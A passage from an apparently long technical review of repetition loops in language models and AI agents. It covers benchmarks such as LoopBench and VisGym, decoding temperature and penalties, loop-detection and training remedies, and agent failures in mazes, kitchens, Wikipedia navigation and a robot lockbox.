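OpenThinker3-1.5B did something similar on a problem about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. It correctly derived that the digits in the odd positions must add up to 18, and so must those in the even positions. It then set aside the last digit but still required the other three even-position digits to add up to 18. That would make the last digit zero, which was not an allowed digit. It identified the contradiction, started over and made the same mistake five more times.

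The student eventually got out of that loop but fell into another, where it kept listing the same sums of three digits. When the researchers had the teacher continue the student's text from that point, all five greedy continuations looped too, although the teacher had found the mistake every time when it continued from the earlier contradiction. Several pages of circular reasoning in the input may therefore be enough to make a model loop even if it would not have started looping on its own.

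### LoopBench

In *Circular Reasoning*, published in January 2026, Duan, Pang and colleagues took the opposite approach and collected tasks that make models loop. Their test, LoopBench, has 700 tasks, 100 for each of seven kinds. Three kinds are long calculations: square roots, long division and Newton's method, which finds a root by repeatedly improving a guess. The others are the Tower of Hanoi (moving a stack of disks between rods), route planning, puzzles about liars and truth-tellers, and puzzles where people deduce hidden numbers from what others know. The instructions require the model to write out every intermediate step.

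Duan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of text loop. In a numerical loop, a model repeats the same digit or group of digits for more than 500 tokens. In a statement loop, it repeats a sentence or a group of sentences. At a temperature of 0.6, the twelve open reasoning models looped on between 15% and 62% of the tasks. Ordinary chat models looped on roughly 18% to 25%, almost always numerically. Statement loops occurred mostly in reasoning models.

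The commercial models of the time looped less often. With extended reasoning on, Claude Opus 4.1 looped on 4.7% of the tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 5.3%, DeepSeek's reasoning model on 12.3%, Qwen-Plus on 15.1%, Doubao-Seed-1.6 on 16.1% and MiMo-V2-Flash on 23.4%. Most of these loops were numerical. On the 30 AIME problems of 2025, the six models together looped once. All six are well behind the leading models of December 2026.

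Some of the tasks make these figures hard to interpret. One is to calculate the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so a correct answer ends in 700 zeros, which would count as a loop for any model that gives each digit its own token. Another is to move 18 disks from one rod to another, moving the first and second disks only once each. That is impossible, because two neighbouring disks that both go straight to the last rod end up in the wrong order. A 32-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek wrote that the puzzle was perhaps impossible, then that the instructions still required moving the disks, and kept repeating these two points. Its reasoning was right, but it failed to stop and reject the question.

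### Whether larger models loop less

The two papers appear to disagree about whether model size affects looping. Pipis and colleagues found that larger models loop less. They tested DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models, which learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1, and the looping rate under greedy decoding fell from 76% at 1.5 billion parameters to 49% at 7 billion and 37% at 32 billion. Duan and colleagues reported no significant correlation with size and concluded that looping comes from how models generate text rather than from limited capacity.

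Much of the disagreement goes away if the two kinds of loop are kept apart. These are the LoopBench rates for two families at temperature 0.6:

| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 7B | 17% | 45% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 14B | 19% | 37% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 32B | 14% | 36% | 50% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 19% | 10% | 29% |
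| Qwen3, 14B | 22% | 5% | 27% |
| Qwen3, 32B | 26% | 4% | 31% |

Statement loops become rarer as models get larger in both families, but numerical loops do not. In Qwen3, numerical loops become more common, so the total hides the drop in statement loops. AIME problems rarely call for hundreds of digits, so Pipis and colleagues probably saw mostly statement loops. Larger models may also be more likely to write out hundreds of digits when told to, which would give them more chances to get stuck, though nobody has tested this.

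The table also shows that model family can matter more than size. Qwen3 at 8 billion parameters had fewer than a third as many statement loops as the distilled model at 32 billion. A later paper, *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026), supports the link with size. It looked at failed attempts on AIME 2025 and counted how often a model returned to a line of reasoning it had already rejected. Models did this in many of the attempts, but larger models did it less often.

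Newer open models still loop. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues found in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) that Google's Gemma 4 models get stuck on long factual lists. When asked for the 88 constellations, the smallest model got most of the first 47 right and then gave "Volans" for every remaining number. It looped in seven of eight runs. The 31-billion-parameter model looped in five of eight runs when asked for the episodes of the television series *The Wire*, but only with its reasoning mode on. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) found that Qwen3.5-4B was often looping when it reasoned at unusual length, and that it did worst on the tasks where it repeated itself most.

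### Why a loop is hard to leave

Duan and colleagues found that statement loops begin before any sentence repeats word for word. They averaged the network's internal activity over each sentence and sorted the sentences into 200 groups by the similarity of those averages. The sequence of groups began to cycle while the model was still making the same few points in new words. Words such as "Wait" and "But" were unusually frequent just before the exact repetition began.

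Once a loop begins, the model's uncertainty about the next token drops toward zero, and its internal activity for the same word becomes nearly identical from one cycle to the next. The usual measure of this uncertainty is entropy, *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the probability of each possible next token. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1 bit, and a 99% to 1% split gives 0.08 bits.

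Duan and colleagues attribute this to the model's attention. Most of the weight goes to the first and the most recent tokens, with little in between, so a graph of the weights is shaped like a V. After a few repetitions, the recent text contains only the loop, and the original problem lies in the part of the input that gets little weight. The measurements fit this account, but they are correlations and do not show that a different attention pattern would have ended the loop.

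Training can also teach this habit directly. Pipis and colleagues made one in a thousand of their star-graph examples an endless trip back and forth between the start and the root. This was too rare to noticeably change the network's early choices, but once it had gone back a few times, the probability of going back again climbed toward 1. At temperature 0.2, the average number of returns rose from about 6 to 34. Internet text contains some passages that repeat many times, so a language model has plenty of similar examples to learn from.

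Top-p sampling can make loops harder to escape. Chen and Wang (2026) point out in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* that with a threshold of 90%, the software discards every alternative to the loop's next token if that token already has a probability of 90% or more. If this happens at every token in the repeated passage, the model can never leave the loop. Chen and Wang had eleven open models continue passages repeated up to 200 times. With top-p at 90%, 71% to 100% of the passages were locked in this way by the end, depending on the model.

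Keeping unlikely tokens lets a model escape a loop, but often only after many repetitions. Suppose a model repeats a sentence of 20 tokens and each token has a probability of 99.9%. The chance of repeating the whole sentence again is 0.999²⁰, or 98%, so the model will repeat it about 50 more times on average. At 99.99% per token, it will repeat it about 500 more times, which takes 10,000 tokens. In Chen and Wang's tests at temperature 0.6, Qwen3-4B looped to the 3,000-token limit in 59 of 360 attempts at lists, tables and similar tasks with its usual settings, and in 53 when no tokens were discarded.

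### What a higher temperature does

Raising the temperature does not change the ranking of a model's choices. At the root of the star graph, the model's learned probabilities are 0.3 for going back and 0.14 for each branch, so at temperature *T*, the odds of going back rather than taking one particular branch are (0.3/0.14)^(1/*T*).

| Temperature | Chance of going back to the start | Chance of taking the right branch |
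|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 10% |
| 1 | 30% | 14% |
| No upper limit | approaches 17% | approaches 17% |

The example walks took the right branch 70% of the time, and the student model doesn't come close to that at any temperature. Raising the temperature stops the walk from going back and forth between two points, but the student still hasn't learned which branch to take.

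Longer answers are one sign of this. In a version of the puzzle where the example walks sometimes tried wrong branches, the student averaged 67 steps at temperature 1, compared with 25 for a perfect learner. At the same temperature, the student reached the goal in 72% of puzzles within a limit that was almost always enough for the teacher. OpenThinker's student models also wrote longer answers than QwQ-32B at high temperatures, even though they had mostly stopped looping.

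Raising the temperature works well when the learning errors are small. In the puzzle with randomly chosen branches, every positive temperature that Pipis and colleagues tried raised the success rate from 44% to about 99%. At temperature 1, the student's walks were as short as the teacher's. How much a higher temperature can help therefore depends on how much the model has failed to learn.

On LoopBench, higher temperatures reduced repeated sentences much more than repeated digits. When Duan and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.1 to 1.0 and allowed more candidate tokens, the distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's statement loops fell from 61% to 4%, while its numerical loops fell only from 31% to 15%. Phi-4-reasoning's numerical loops rose from 20% to 39%.

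Extra randomness can also make results worse. In *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026), models wrote reviews of stories and scored them. Moving from greedy decoding to temperature 1 reduced loops from 14.5% to 4.5% but slightly lowered agreement with human scores, from 0.497 to 0.482, where 1 is perfect agreement. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (2026) provides the clearest evidence. Before the company trained its model not to loop, the model's test scores rose with temperature, but afterwards it scored best with almost no randomness. Much of the benefit that people had attributed to wider exploration seems to have come from escaping loops.

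### Detecting and penalizing repetition

Because the meaning repeats before the words do, software can sometimes see a loop coming. Duan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to give each sentence a score *x*ᵢ for how much the network's internal activity resembles that of a loop. A running total then adds up the evidence:

*S*ᵢ = max(0, *S*ᵢ₋₁ + *x*ᵢ − *r*)

Here *r* is the average score in normal reasoning, so ordinary fluctuations cancel out and only a sustained rise pushes *S* up. The alarm goes off when *S* stays above a threshold for several sentences in a row. On eight models, it went off before 64% to 76% of statement loops, typically more than 40 sentences ahead. It also went off in 24% to 34% of responses that never looped.

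That false alarm rate is a serious drawback for a model that seldom loops. If 5% of responses loop, and the detector catches 75% of them with false alarms in 28% of the rest, only about one alarm in eight is real (3.75 out of every 30.35). The harm from false alarms depends on how the system responds to them. The researchers inserted a sentence telling the model to conclude and give its answer. Doing so at the early warning, rather than after three repetitions, raised the share of responses that finished their reasoning by 2 to 8 percentage points. However, a finished response may still be wrong, and a false alarm could cut off reasoning that was going well.

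A repetition penalty is simpler. It lowers the score of tokens that have already appeared. Chen and Wang show that a penalty with a fixed maximum fails once the repeated tokens' score advantage exceeds that maximum. A stronger penalty damages text in which repetition is necessary. Lazaridis and colleagues raised the penalty on a Gemma 4 model and asked it 30 times for a Rust program. In 22 cases the code deteriorated until it hit the length limit. After using the correct command "writeln!" a few times, the model switched to "writable!", which does not exist.

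Chen and Wang propose a penalty that grows with the number of times the same continuation has already followed the same 24 tokens. Added to DRY, a widely used penalty on repeated phrases, it cut the number of loops that ran to the limit from 150 in 1,800 attempts to none. DRY lowers accuracy on mathematics by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points because derivations constantly reuse expressions. The new penalty alone kept accuracy at its usual level and left one loop that ran to the limit.

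### Training models not to loop

Since the errors come from learning, changing the training is the more direct remedy. For the random-branch puzzle, Pipis and colleagues changed the training examples so that walks were slightly less likely to retake a branch. Greedy decoding then never revisited a branch and solved every puzzle.

Liquid AI's method, Antidoom, collects a model's own looping responses and finds the token where each loop begins, which is the first token of the first repetition. It then trains the model to prefer other tokens that it had already ranked as plausible there, while barely changing its other probabilities. The most common starting token was "the", followed by "So", "Alternatively" and "Wait". Antidoom reduced the looping rate of an early version of LFM2.5-2.6B from 10.2% to 1.4%, and that of Qwen3.5-4B from 22.9% to 1% under greedy decoding. The training taught the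 models no new mathematics, but their test scores also rose because they could now reach answers they were already capable of producing. Training for too long often created new loops.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, may also work. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* (2026) had a looping rate of 15.7% midway through training, 15.0% after imitating example answers, 4.3% after learning from pairs of better and worse answers, and 0.4% after reinforcement learning. But in the Phi-4 family, the version with light reinforcement learning looped about as often as the one without (45% and 43%). The amount of training and the choice of rewards probably matter a great deal. *Jais 3*'s developers (2026) applied a version of Antidoom to all six models in their Arabic-centred family, which range from 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters.

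Lazaridis and colleagues instead edited Gemma 4 models after training, changing two units in the smallest and about a thousand in the largest. On prompts and random seeds not used to choose the edits, loops fell from 46 to 12 in 384 responses, with no detectable loss on general tests. But when the two larger models were allowed longer responses, their remaining failures changed from loops to spending thousands of tokens correcting and re-correcting a fact they could not recall.

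Stopping the repetition helps only if the model takes a better action instead. *DeLoop* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to prefer other actions to the ones it kept repeating. The model worked as an agent on text-based tasks, with a shortened record of its history. The share of action loops fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, but the success rate rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%. Some repetition was also useful. Of the repeated actions that remained after training, 70% gave the agent new information, compared with 30% before training.

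## Visual puzzles played one move at a time

The agent trained with *DeLoop* read about its surroundings in text. An agent that works from pictures can also get stuck because it doesn't see that its last move failed. In *VisGym*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a set of visual puzzles that let them vary what an agent sees, what it remembers and what feedback it gets.

VisGym, which came out in January, has 17 environments. Some use simple drawings, in which the model finds its way through a maze, slides blocks, fits patches into a grid or moves a match to correct an equation made of matchsticks. Others use photographs and video, with tasks such as solving a jigsaw, restoring a picture's colours or putting shuffled frames in order. The rest involve three-dimensional tasks, such as turning an object to match a target or moving a simulated robot arm.

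After each action, the model receives a new picture and a short written note on whether the action worked. Its input also contains all the earlier pictures, actions and notes. It has 20 steps in most easy puzzles and 30 in most hard ones, and every puzzle can be solved within its limit. The score for each attempt is either success or failure.

Wang and colleagues gave each of 12 models 70 attempts per puzzle and setting. Gemini 3 Pro did best, solving 46.6% of the easy puzzles and 26.0% of the hard ones. The models' average success rate was above 20% for counting objects and pointing to them, but only about 1% for rotating 3D objects and fitting patches. Jigsaw scores fell almost to zero when the grid grew from 2 by 2, which has 24 possible arrangements, to 3 by 3, which has 362,880.

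All 12 models date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores are a poor guide to what the leading models of December 2026 can do. Models of the time could also do better with training. After Wang and colleagues trained a model with only 7 billion parameters on example solutions, it beat all 12 on most of the puzzles.

### Nineteen moves in a maze

One of Claude Sonnet 4's attempts, in a 9-by-9 maze, shows how an agent gets stuck. The agent is near the bottom right, and the goal is at the top left.

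The agent's first move, to the left, hits a wall. It then goes up four squares and left two. Move 8, left again, hits a wall, and so does move 9, up. The agent goes down a square and tries left, which fails, then goes down another square, where left and down both fail. It goes back up two squares, so after move 16 it is where it was after move 7.

The model writes that it is back at this position and has only three steps left. It tries left and then up again, and hits the same two walls. Before move 19, it writes that down is the only open direction, although it had entered this square from the right. It goes down one square and uses its last step to stop.

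Eight of the 19 moves hit walls, and the agent never tried moving right, probably because the goal was up and to the left. Poor perception explains much of this, since the whole maze was visible from the start, but it doesn't explain moves 17 and 18. By then the model had recognized the square it was on, and its input contained written notes that left and up had failed from there.

GPT-5 went into a simpler action loop on a 2-by-2 jigsaw. It swapped the top two pieces six times in a row, and since every second swap undid the one before, the puzzle ended up as it began. Another available action could have placed all four pieces at once.

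### How a model labelled the failures

To find out how common such behaviour was, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 describe what went wrong in each attempt, then used software to group similar descriptions. They inspected the most common groups by hand and settled on four kinds of failure. GPT-4.1 then labelled every attempt, sometimes with more than one kind.

It found action loops in more than 60% of attempts. Stopping too early was the next most common failure, followed by losing track of what had already happened, as Claude did in the maze, and ignoring visual evidence. In maze tasks, models ignored visual evidence in as many as 70% of attempts.

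These figures are rough. The labelling instructions describe a loop as repeating nearly the same action without progress, but they don't specify how many repetitions count. GPT-4.1 also had to judge progress from pictures that other models of its generation often misread. The instructions define stopping early as stopping before the step limit and make no exception for solved puzzles, so a literal reading would include every success before the limit. Wang and colleagues don't report comparing GPT-4.1's labels with human labels.

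Some attempts combine several failures. Given a matchstick equation, Gemma 3 27B appears to have mistaken the numbers marking each symbol's position for the equation itself. It made ten illegal moves, twice tried to undo a move when there was nothing to undo, and gave up at step 13 of 30.

### Changing one thing at a time

Wang and colleagues then made four changes to selected puzzles and tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two open models, Qwen3-VL-235B and GLM-4.5V.

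| Change | What it tests | Success | Labelled action loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle drawn in text characters | Whether seeing or planning is the obstacle | Often three to four times higher for GPT-5, mixed for Gemini | Much rarer, except with matchstick equations |
| Different numbers of past turns kept | How much memory helps | Best with about four turns | Rarer with more history |
| No written feedback | Whether the model can see that a move failed | Lower on average for all four models | Rarer |
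| Goal picture shown at the start | Whether working out the goal is the obstacle | Higher in most cases | Rarer |

The text version is the most direct test of perception, because the model gets the same maze without having to find the walls in an image. GPT-5's large improvement suggests that poor perception limited it more than poor planning did. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved on one puzzle, got worse on another and stayed about the same on two. The open models did badly with both text and pictures, so better perception alone would not have been enough for them.

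All four models did better on the matchstick equation when given the picture. Large digits built from text characters are distorted, so reading them is a perceptual problem too.

A model that sees only the current turn is close to the memoryless agent described earlier, which repeats its move whenever the picture stays the same. Including earlier turns lets it see what it has just tried. Success rose as the model was given more turns, up to about four, then fell when it had the full history. But the best length varied. Long histories helped Gemini 2.5 Pro in the maze but hurt it on sliding blocks. They also helped GPT-5 in a puzzle where the model has to discover how far each move shifts a matchstick.

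Wang and colleagues suggest that a model given too much history falls back on a default move, such as always going left. But they report fewer action loops with the full history, so more looping can't be why success fell. Outdated pictures may have caused other mistakes.

Removing the written feedback lowered success, as one would expect if models have trouble seeing that a move has failed, but GPT-4.1 also found fewer loops. The labelling may partly explain this. To save money, Wang and colleagues did not show GPT-4.1 the pictures from these runs, so without the written feedback it had little evidence that a repeated move wasn't working. Models also gave up less often, since they were no longer told that their moves were illegal.

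Showing the goal picture helped overall, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse with it on the matchstick equation and on a puzzle about ordering zoomed-in views of a photograph. They often stopped while their picture still visibly differed from the goal. Wang and colleagues showed Gemini 100 pairs of starting and goal pictures and asked whether the two looked exactly the same. It wrongly answered yes for 80% of the zoom pairs and 57% of the matchstick pairs, compared with 2% of the jigsaw pairs. Missing these differences would explain why it stopped early.

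### Collisions and camera moves in SpaceAct

In October, *SpaceAct* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten much newer models on 3D puzzles made of toy bricks and mechanical parts. In one task, the agent has to pass an awkwardly shaped block through holes in several walls. It gets no coordinates, so it must turn the camera, read rulers in the scene and specify each movement as a distance or an angle. If something collides, the software stops the movement and returns a picture with the point of contact highlighted. The agent has 100 turns and can take up to five actions in most of them.

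On the 44 hardest tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 93.2%, GPT-6 Astra 84.1% and Gemini 4 Argon 65.9%. The other seven models solved between 7% and 43%. Opus 5.5 succeeded in every run it finished, and server errors cut off the other three.

Shi and colleagues classified 227 unsolved attempts by fixed rules rather than another model's judgement. An attempt counts as a collision loop if at least 40% of its turns include a collision, and as an observation loop if at least 60% of its actions move the camera. Collision loops made up 24% of the attempts and observation loops 22%, for a total of 46%. With other thresholds, the total ranged from 26% to 62%. These rules are looser than the usual meaning of an action loop, because they also count attempts in which the agent hits a different obstacle each time.

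Collisions tended to come in runs. GPT-6 Astra collided on about one turn in eight overall, but on 44% of turns right after a collision. The other models' rates after a collision ranged from 52% to 71%.

But an agent that collides repeatedly is not always stuck. In one task, a ring has to follow a spiral wire behind a screen, and the agent can see only the wire's shadow and its reflection in a tilted mirror. Opus 5.5 and Qwen 3.8 Max both used collisions to measure where the wire was. Opus 5.5 solved the task in 34 turns with 15 collisions. Qwen misread the direction of the shadow's slope and got one of its rules about contact backwards. It collided 93 times and got less than halfway.

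To separate planning from perception, Shi and colleagues gave seven models a correct high-level plan for eight tasks. They then added the layout of the scene and the exact 3D position, on every turn, of the part the agent was moving. Scores run from 0 to 100, with deductions for collisions and wasted actions.

| Models | Measure | No help | With plan | With plan and exact positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
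| Three strongest | Score | 65.1 | 80.3 | 96.6 |
| | Collisions per attempt | 5.2 | 5.2 | 0.5 |
| Four weaker | Score | 10.9 | 35.3 | 81.8 |
| | Collisions per attempt | 21.5 | 28.0 | 4.6 |

The plan raised scores without reducing collisions. The weaker models collided more often, since the plan gave them a route but they still got the positions of objects wrong. About 90% of their gain from the plan came from two tasks, a gravity maze and a gear train, where the main difficulty was finding the right sequence of steps. Giving the models exact positions removed most of the collisions in both groups.

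Memory mattered less in this test. SpaceAct's harness keeps the last ten turns of text, the last two images and a note that the model rewrites as it goes. Removing the note only lowered the seven models' average score from 31.8 to 29.5. Leaving out the picture of the contact point also barely changed the score, but it raised collisions from 14.6 to 23.2 per attempt.

### Impossible actions in a simulated kitchen

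Household tasks require less geometry, but an agent still has to observe its surroundings. *AsgardBench* (Tupini, Liden and colleagues, March 2026) tests this with 108 tasks, most of them in simulated kitchens. The simulator moves the agent to any object it names, so the agent doesn't have to navigate, but it does have to see whether a mug is dirty or the sink is full and change its plan accordingly. On every turn the model writes out all the remaining steps, but the simulator carries out only the first one and reports success or failure without giving a reason.

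Claude Opus 4.5 completed 76.5% of the tasks, Gemini 3 Pro 72.5% and GPT-5.2 71.3%. Without images, their scores fell to 36.1%, 35.2% and 25.0%.

An attempt ends after ten impossible actions in a row, after more than eight repetitions of the same action or sequence, or when the agent uses too many steps. Weaker models' attempts often ended in repetition or a run of impossible actions, while stronger models more often ran out of steps. Microsoft's *AsgardBench* announcement gives the example of an agent trying to clean a mug that is not in the sink.

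Tupini and colleagues also print a history in which the agent tries to drink from a mug twice, turns to the sink, and then tries the mug three more times. The model's instructions prohibited choosing the same action and object twice in a row, and the history in its input marked every attempt to drink as a failure.

Explaining why an action had failed helped some models much more than others. GPT-4o's score rose from 23.4% to 41.2%, while Kimi-K2.5, a much stronger model, slipped from 68.8% to 66.4%. Qwen3-VL scored higher with explanations and no images (38.3%) than with images and no explanations (32.4%). For a model with weak perception, a written explanation can partly replace the image, so detailed error messages can hide how weak that perception is.

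### Loops among Wikipedia links

Testing models on a text-only task can show whether action loops have causes other than misread pictures. In *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues, February 2026), models try to get from one Wikipedia page to another by following links. The model sees the titles of up to 50 links and a list of the pages it has visited, and it has 30 steps. Gemini 3.1 won 96% of the easy games, where the shortest route takes three or four clicks, but only 29% of the hard ones, where it takes seven or eight.

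In one hard game, Gemini 3 was looking for Rojhuwas, a village in northern India. At step 8 it went from Rewari, the district's main town, to the nearby town of Bawal, then went back and forth between the two for nearly all of the remaining steps. Claude Opus 4.5, playing the same game, reached a page called Beri whose only links were to itself and to Berry. It read both links and its own history correctly, but it chose Beri three times before trying Berry, even after writing that this looked like a loop.

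Any game in which a model visits a page more than once counts as having a loop. Ziomek and colleagues found that for each additional percentage point of games with loops, a model's success rate was about one point lower. They take this as evidence that models replan badly, but the relationship is close to automatic. A model that hasn't won keeps clicking, so it is likely to revisit a page eventually. If *L* is the share of games with a loop and *R* is the share of those that the model still wins, and if it wins every game without a loop, its success rate is

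*S* = (1 − *L*) + *L* × *R*.

Gemini 3 looped in 13% of the easy games and won 62% of those, so the formula gives a success rate of 95%, which matches its actual score. Llama 3.3 70B looped in 73% of the medium games and won 17% of those, so the formula gives 39%, which also matches.

The recovery rate is therefore the more informative number. Kimi K2 looped in 73% of medium games, as did Llama, but it won 29% of them. On hard games, most models almost never recovered. Claude Opus 4.5 did best with 12%, followed by Gemini 3 with 10%. Stronger models get out of loops more often, but in early 2026 that advantage was small when the route was long.

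### How much of the looping perception explains

Perception probably causes most failures in tasks that depend on exact positions. In SpaceAct, adding positions to the plan removed about 90% of the three strongest models' collisions and 84% of the weaker models'. These percentages are best treated as upper limits on perception's share, because providing exact positions on every turn also removes the need to remember where things are. They cover only collisions, and Shi and colleagues did not publish loop rates for these runs.

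The VisGym training experiments show how much skills other than perception matter. On most puzzles, training the language model improved results more than training the image encoder. In the matchstick puzzle with unknown move sizes, the model succeeded 70.0% of the time when its training examples began with two small test moves, and 32.9% of the time when they did not. Both versions worked from the same kind of pictures, but the first had learned to test what its moves did before relying on them.

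Poor perception therefore explains the start of many of these loops better than it explains why they continue. Claude in the maze and the agent with the mug both repeated their failures despite having a written record of them, and the Wikipedia players got stuck in loops without any pictures involved.

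## A mechanical puzzle box where worse vision gave better results

The Wikipedia players got stuck in loops even though they knew exactly which page they were on. In May, Zenkri and Brock (2026) reported in *Probing Embodied LLMs* that a model directing a robot arm solved a mechanical puzzle faster when given photographs, which it often misread, than when given an exact written description.

The puzzle is a lockbox, a set of moving parts that block one another, so an agent has to move them in the right order. Biologists use lockboxes to study problem solving in cockatoos, raccoons, elephants and other animals, according to *A Biologically Inspired Design Principle for Building Robust Robotic Systems* (Li, Zenkri and colleagues, 2024), which describes the robot used here. This lockbox is a wooden panel with two sliding joints and two rotating ones. Each joint has two positions, and whether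 it can move depends on the positions of the others. The goal is to pull the leftmost rotating joint. Nobody tells the agent which joint blocks which, so it has to find out by trying them.

OpenAI's reasoning model o1 chose one joint at a time, and the arm tried to move it. The arm then returned to its starting position, and o1 received a new observation. This was a colour image in one condition, a colour image with depth (the distance from the camera to each point) in another, and a written list of every joint's exact position in the third. Zenkri and Brock ran ten trials per condition, of up to 20 moves each. OpenAI fixes o1's temperature at 1, so its choices were partly random in all three conditions.

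o1 solved the box in eight of the ten trials in every condition. It reached that 80% after 11 moves with colour images and 15 with the exact state, and the depth condition mostly fell in between. Yet o1 misjudged the outcomes of its moves far more often with images. On average it got 21.7% of them wrong with colour images, 26.8% with depth and 4.9% with the exact state. The errors with the exact state can't be errors of vision. There were six of them, in four of the trials, and Zenkri and Brock think o1 most likely made up changes that contradicted the list.

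They also ran a simple strategy, modelled on how people approach such puzzles, that works out the blocking pattern by trial and error. It solved the box every time and reached 80% within 9 moves. Since it too received only the exact state, the written list contained enough information to solve the box quickly.

### How much ten trials can show

The difference in speed rests on very little data. o1 succeeded in exactly eight of ten trials in each condition, so the move at which it reached 80% is the length of its slowest success, and the comparison of 11 moves with 15 involves only two trials. Colour images were also ahead at most earlier points, which adds some support. The 80% is uncertain too, because eight successes in ten trials is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

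Calling the photographs "worse" is also debatable. The written state gives the joints' positions but not their shapes, while a photograph may show that one bar blocks another. That clue to the mechanism could help a model do better with photographs, even though it makes mistakes reading them.

The two image conditions also don't fit the idea that mistakes help. o1 misread more outcomes and was slower with depth than without it. Zenkri and Brock say the reason is unclear.

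### Reversing the outcomes at random

To rule out visual clues, Zenkri and Brock built a text-only simulation of the lockbox with the same interlocking structure. They used GPT-4o instead of o1, partly because o1 would have cost too much for so many trials. After each move, the simulation reversed the reported outcome with a fixed probability. For example, it might report that a joint had not moved when it had, but this did not affect the joint's actual position. They ran 30 trials at each of seven noise levels, from 0% to 60%.

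GPT-4o solved the box in 7 out of 30 trials (23.3%) when reports were accurate. Its success rate peaked at about 2.85 times that, or roughly 20 out of 30, when the simulation reversed 40% of the outcomes. The rate fell at higher noise levels.

Chance alone would produce a gap this wide about once in 600 comparisons, or once in 100 after correcting for 40% being the best of six noise levels. The effect is therefore probably real for GPT-4o on this box.

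A report that is wrong 40% of the time carries very little information. If a joint is equally likely to move or stay put, an accurate report provides 1 bit. When 40% of reports are reversed, each one provides only about 0.03 bits, which is 1 bit minus the entropy of a 40% to 60% split (0.97 bits). An agent could recover a little more by comparing reports, but GPT-4o still did best when its feedback carried almost no information. If it had been working out the mechanism from that feedback, it should have done worse.

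### How one false report can break a cycle

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a lockbox has joints A, B and C and a target, all closed at the start. A and C can always move. B can move only while A is open, and the target can move only while B is open. The agent usually tries A, C and the target in turn, and tries B only when A seems stuck.

| Move | Joint | What happens | What the agent reads |
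|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Opens | Opened |
| 2 | C | Opens | Opened |
| 3 | Target | Blocked | Blocked |
| 4 | A | Closes | Closed |
| 5 | C | Closes | Closed |
| 6 | Target | Blocked | Blocked |
| 7 | A | Opens | Stayed closed (false) |
| 8 | B | Opens | Opened |
| 9 | Target | Opens | Opened |

After move 6, every joint is back where it began. With accurate reports, the agent would repeat the same six moves until it ran out of steps. The false report at move 7 makes it try B, which moves because A is open. The agent then opens the box while still believing A is closed.

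Whether a false report helps depends on luck. If it had come at move 4, the agent would have tried B while A was closed, and B would not have moved. A false report at move 8 might have led the agent to give up on the right joint. More noise gives the agent more chances to break the cycle, but also makes it more likely to abandon a move that worked.

False reports give the stuck agent a small chance of escape at each step, which it otherwise lacks. An agent that picked one of the four joints at random on every move would open this invented box within 20 moves about 61% of the time, while the agent with accurate reports and a fixed habit would never open it. The 61% doesn't apply to the real lockbox, which may be harder or easier to open by luck.

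### Whether fewer loops explain the gain

Zenkri and Brock suspected that noise helped GPT-4o by breaking up repetition. They defined an action loop as any sequence of three or more actions that appears at least twice in the same trial. The repeats don't have to be consecutive, and the agent may have made progress in between.

Loop frequency was negatively correlated with success (−0.69). Loops were most common with accurate reports, at about 80%. They were about 26% less common at the 40% noise level, where success peaked, and became more common again at higher noise levels.

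Some of this correlation probably comes from how a loop is defined. Four joints allow only 64 different sequences of three moves, and a 20-move trial contains 18 overlapping ones. An agent choosing joints at random would produce a loop in roughly three-quarters of 20-move trials, but in fewer than a tenth of eight-move trials. Failed trials run to the full 20 moves, so, as in the Wikipedia games, success and loops would be negatively correlated even if the loops did no harm.

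A better test is to suppress the loops directly and see whether success improves. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) did this with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, by preventing it from writing any tool call that had already failed. The share of its failed actions that exactly repeated an earlier failure fell from 31% to 8%, but its success rate stayed at 42% across 24 tasks. The *DeLoop* training, which had barely changed Qwen3-8B's success rate, raised the larger Qwen3-32B's from 37.7% to 44.8% and cut the share of tasks with loops from 38.5% to 12.9%. Fewer loops could therefore account for some of GPT-4o's gain, but reducing loops doesn't always improve success.

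Gumaan also suggests why accurate feedback may fail to stop a loop. In six models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, he measured the probability of repeating a failed call rather than choosing one of three alternatives. The average rose from 6% to 54% once the call and its error message were in the input. About 83% of the effect came from the text of the call itself, regardless of the message's content.

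Copying of this kind would explain why a true report doesn't end a loop, but not why a false one would, because reversing the outcome leaves the action in the input, where the model can still copy it. GPT-4o is far larger than these models, and the reported outcome may influence it more.

The simulation also does little to explain why o1 was slower with the exact state. Given accurate written states, o1 solved its lockbox 80% of the time and GPT-4o only 23%, so o1 may not have had GPT-4o's problem with loops. Zenkri and Brock present the simulation as evidence for a plausible mechanism, not as an explanation of the robot trials.

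Their case against relying on success rates is stronger, because it doesn't depend on loops. GPT-4o's success rate nearly tripled while its information got worse, so the increase can't be evidence that it understood the box better. A solved box counts the same whether the agent worked out the mechanism or made a lucky mistake. A second attempt at the same box, with the agent's notes from the first, would be more informative, since an agent that had understood the mechanism could go straight to the solution.

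### Newer models on a similar box

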